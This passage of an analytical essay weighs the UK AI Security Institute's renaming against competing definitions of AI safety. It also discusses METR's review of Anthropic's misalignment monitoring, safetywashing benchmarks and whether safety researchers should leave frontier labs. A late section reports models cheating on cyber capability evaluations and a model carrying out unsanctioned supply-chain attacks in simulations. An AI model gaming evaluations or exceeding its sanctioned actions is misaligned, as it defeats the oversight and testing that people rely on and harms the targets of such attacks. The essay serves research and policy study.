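The renaming looks worse if every harm from AI counts. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that complaint at the time. A new model might, for example, rank women below equally qualified men for engineering jobs. The institute's remit in 2023 covered testing for this, but after February 2025 its ministers no longer wanted it to concentrate on such things. Kyle replied that his department had other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias. That would be a good answer if one of those programmes tested the newest models before release, but funding remedies is a different job, and such testing requires the kind of access to companies that the institute has.

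A third judge might care most about public control, meaning whether people outside the companies can find out what AI systems do and use institutions that answer to them to stop what they reject. When ministers launched the institute, they promised to make sure that developers were not "marking their own homework". But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The same was true in 2023, so there was little public control to lose, and comparing the institute before and after its renaming shows little loss.

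The institute may have become less open. It works closely with defence and security bodies, and it says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because they are sensitive. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own. The agreement with Anthropic is also a concern, because a government that hopes a company will help the economy grow has a motive to avoid quarrelling with it over a test result, though there is no evidence that this government has done so.

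| Baseline | Verdict on the renaming | A finding that could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risk | Little harm, perhaps some benefit | Crime work took staff or computing power away from research on loss of control |
| All harms from AI | A loss, though smaller than it first appeared | Another public body tests new models for discrimination before release |
| Public control | Poor before and after, and possibly less open | The new security partners led Parliament to give the institute legal powers over companies |

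The three judges could agree on every date and document and still disagree about secrecy. A judge worried about pandemics will want the institute to keep secret exactly how a model helped with a pathogen. One worried about public control will ask who checks the institute if nobody outside government can read its results. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The first and third judges could both support that statement, but the third would care a great deal about which humans have control.

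### A disputed original purpose

The original purpose of AI safety can't settle which of these baselines to use because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) show in *What Is AI Safety?*, researchers understand the field in different ways. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias and privacy counts as much as work on machines that escape control. Many researchers define their field in roughly this way, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice they often follow a narrower Catastrophic Conception, on which AI safety is about disasters that future systems might cause. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical work and many proposals for laws.

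Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception. They think it explains what the central research programmes have in common, and that adopting it would reduce harm because funders and governments would compare projects on their merits instead of ignoring some as outside the field. This argument is about what the field ought to be, so it can't show that anyone betrayed the founders by neglecting bias. They themselves say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

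They note that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. A critic who judges the renaming by public control is therefore using a standard that lies partly outside AI safety, even on the broad conception. This isn't a flaw in the standard, but the critic should say that the institute falls short of what a democracy needs, not that it has betrayed AI safety.

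*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, helps to explain where the narrower conception gets its strength. They examined the online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions through which people enter the field and learn what counts as good work. They traced many of the field's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to the study of threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", a description that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote.

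That is good evidence about one influential community. But the choice of forums and competitions partly determines the answer, since a researcher who has worked for years on discriminatory software may never have taken part in any of them. The British institute is also distinct from this community. The renaming removed almost nothing that belonged to the older, narrower idea of the field, but it removed a large part of one of the four areas in the institute's own first remit. People who say that "AI safety" was betrayed in February 2025 often switch between these two standards.

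### Why a verdict needs skill and access

Even if everyone agreed to use catastrophic risk as the only baseline for judging AI companies, they would still have to find out how large that risk is. This raises Collins and Yearley's question about expertise in a harder form, because the companies own most of the evidence.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

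Somebody who recorded only that the company and its reviewer agreed the risk was low would miss the most important part, which is why it was low. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the finding will become less reassuring as they improve, though it might last longer if the risk were low because the training had worked. METR's staff had to understand how people test and monitor these models to see which reason the evidence supported.

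METR also needed to see material that the public couldn't. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public version would have been too reassured. Even with this access, METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

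ANT is useful for examining an arrangement like this one. Anthropic is an obligatory passage point for anyone who wants to review its private evidence, so it makes sense to ask what a reviewer has to accept in return for access, and whether a reviewer who was harsh last year gets the same access this year. The answers would help readers decide how far to trust a favourable review, but they wouldn't show whether the monitoring works.

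Independent checks also seem to be rare in the research behind such claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for the share with independent checks runs up to about 28%. Navaie is preparing a larger sample with a second coder.

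### The attempt to measure "safetywashing"

A field can also win allies by presenting ordinary progress as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked how often AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure anything other than how capable a model is. If a benchmark measures only capability, a company that builds a more capable model can report an advance in safety without having done any safety research.

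Ren and colleagues took the results of dozens of models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a method called principal component analysis, they found the single weighted combination of these results that captured the most variation between the models, roughly three quarters of it. Each model's value on this combination became its capabilities score. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is

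ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings match exactly.

Five invented models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. On one safety test they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and we learn little from the test that we couldn't have guessed from capability. On another test they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is 0.3, so this test measures something else, though perhaps only noise.

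Several well-known benchmarks resembled the first test. One on moral judgement and another on common falsehoods both had correlations of around 0.8 with capability. Scores on tests of social bias and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not improve with capability in the same way. Two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right more often, had a correlation above 0.9 with capability. The other measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.2.

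This is one of the few attempts to put a number on a cost of translation, and it works because Ren and colleagues supplied a baseline by assuming that safety research should achieve something that making models more capable would not have achieved anyway. That assumption is sensible for a funder deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't mean that a benchmark with a high correlation measures something unimportant. If better models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even if no safety researcher deserves the credit. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark matters either.

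Later results have made both sides of the comparison harder to trust. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same month it published evidence that the usual caps on computing power change how capable an agent appears. In September, however, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. On that test, at least, nobody could pass off the newer model's greater ability as safety.

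### Leaving or staying

In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the companies that build the most advanced models. A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published one of the fullest cases for the other side, explaining why he was leaving a charitable funder to work at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude. He thought that this technology might well destroy humanity's future, but he still expected to do more good inside the company than outside it.

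Bengio and Carlsmith both fear catastrophe, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain why their advice differs. The two positions differ mostly on factual or counterfactual questions, such as whether safety staff change what a company releases or mainly make it look responsible. METR's review gives some support to sceptics, since it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limits and not to the safeguards that such staff build. Those who stay can reply that the safeguards will matter when the models are more capable, and that somebody has to develop them before then.

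It also matters who would replace those who leave. If a company replaces a careful researcher with someone equally careful, her departure changes little there and frees her to do something else, but if her replacement approves everything, the loss could be large. How much she could do outside is just as uncertain. She could speak more freely, but she would lose access to the private evidence that made METR less confident in Anthropic's monitoring.

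The answer may also depend on how many people leave. Suppose a company employs 100 safety researchers and needs 60 of them to complete the tests its rules require before a launch. If one leaves, the other 99 finish the tests and the launch goes ahead, so she may conclude that leaving was pointless. If 50 leave together, the company must delay or break its rules in public. Someone deciding alone and someone advising a whole profession can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The value of leaving as a group then depends on whether the company would delay. Its own staff are best placed to guess, but their salaries and friendships depend on the answer.

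ANT can supply some of the missing evidence. A researcher could follow people who have left and find out whether their projects continued, who took over their duties, and whether anybody outside listened to them. She could also ask those who stayed to name a decision that went differently because of them, then check their answers with the colleagues who wanted the opposite.

### What a strategist can take from ANT

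Suppose a company offers six independent safety researchers early access to its models, on condition that it can read their papers before publication. An actor-network theorist would ask what each side needs from the other, and whether the researchers could get the same access elsewhere. She would compare the group's descriptions of its work before and after the agreement, to see whether "testing whether the model is dangerous" had become "helping to improve the model". She would look for people whom the agreement affects but doesn't mention, such as the users of a product whose faults the researchers may no longer report promptly. She would also treat the publication clause as an actant, because it could change what the researchers choose to study even if the company never objects to a paper.

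This would help the six see what they might be giving up. To decide whether to accept, they would have to add questions that ANT doesn't answer:

- Which harms are they trying to prevent, and how much delay in warning the public would be too much?
- Are they right that this company's models are the ones most worth testing, and has anyone who disagrees checked their reasons?
- What would the six of them do next year without the access?
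- If they found something alarming, who could stop the release?
- What would the company have to do for them to walk away?

They should write down their answers before they sign. In three years they may believe that they never cared much about publishing quickly, and without the note they could not tell whether they had learned something or had got used to the arrangement.
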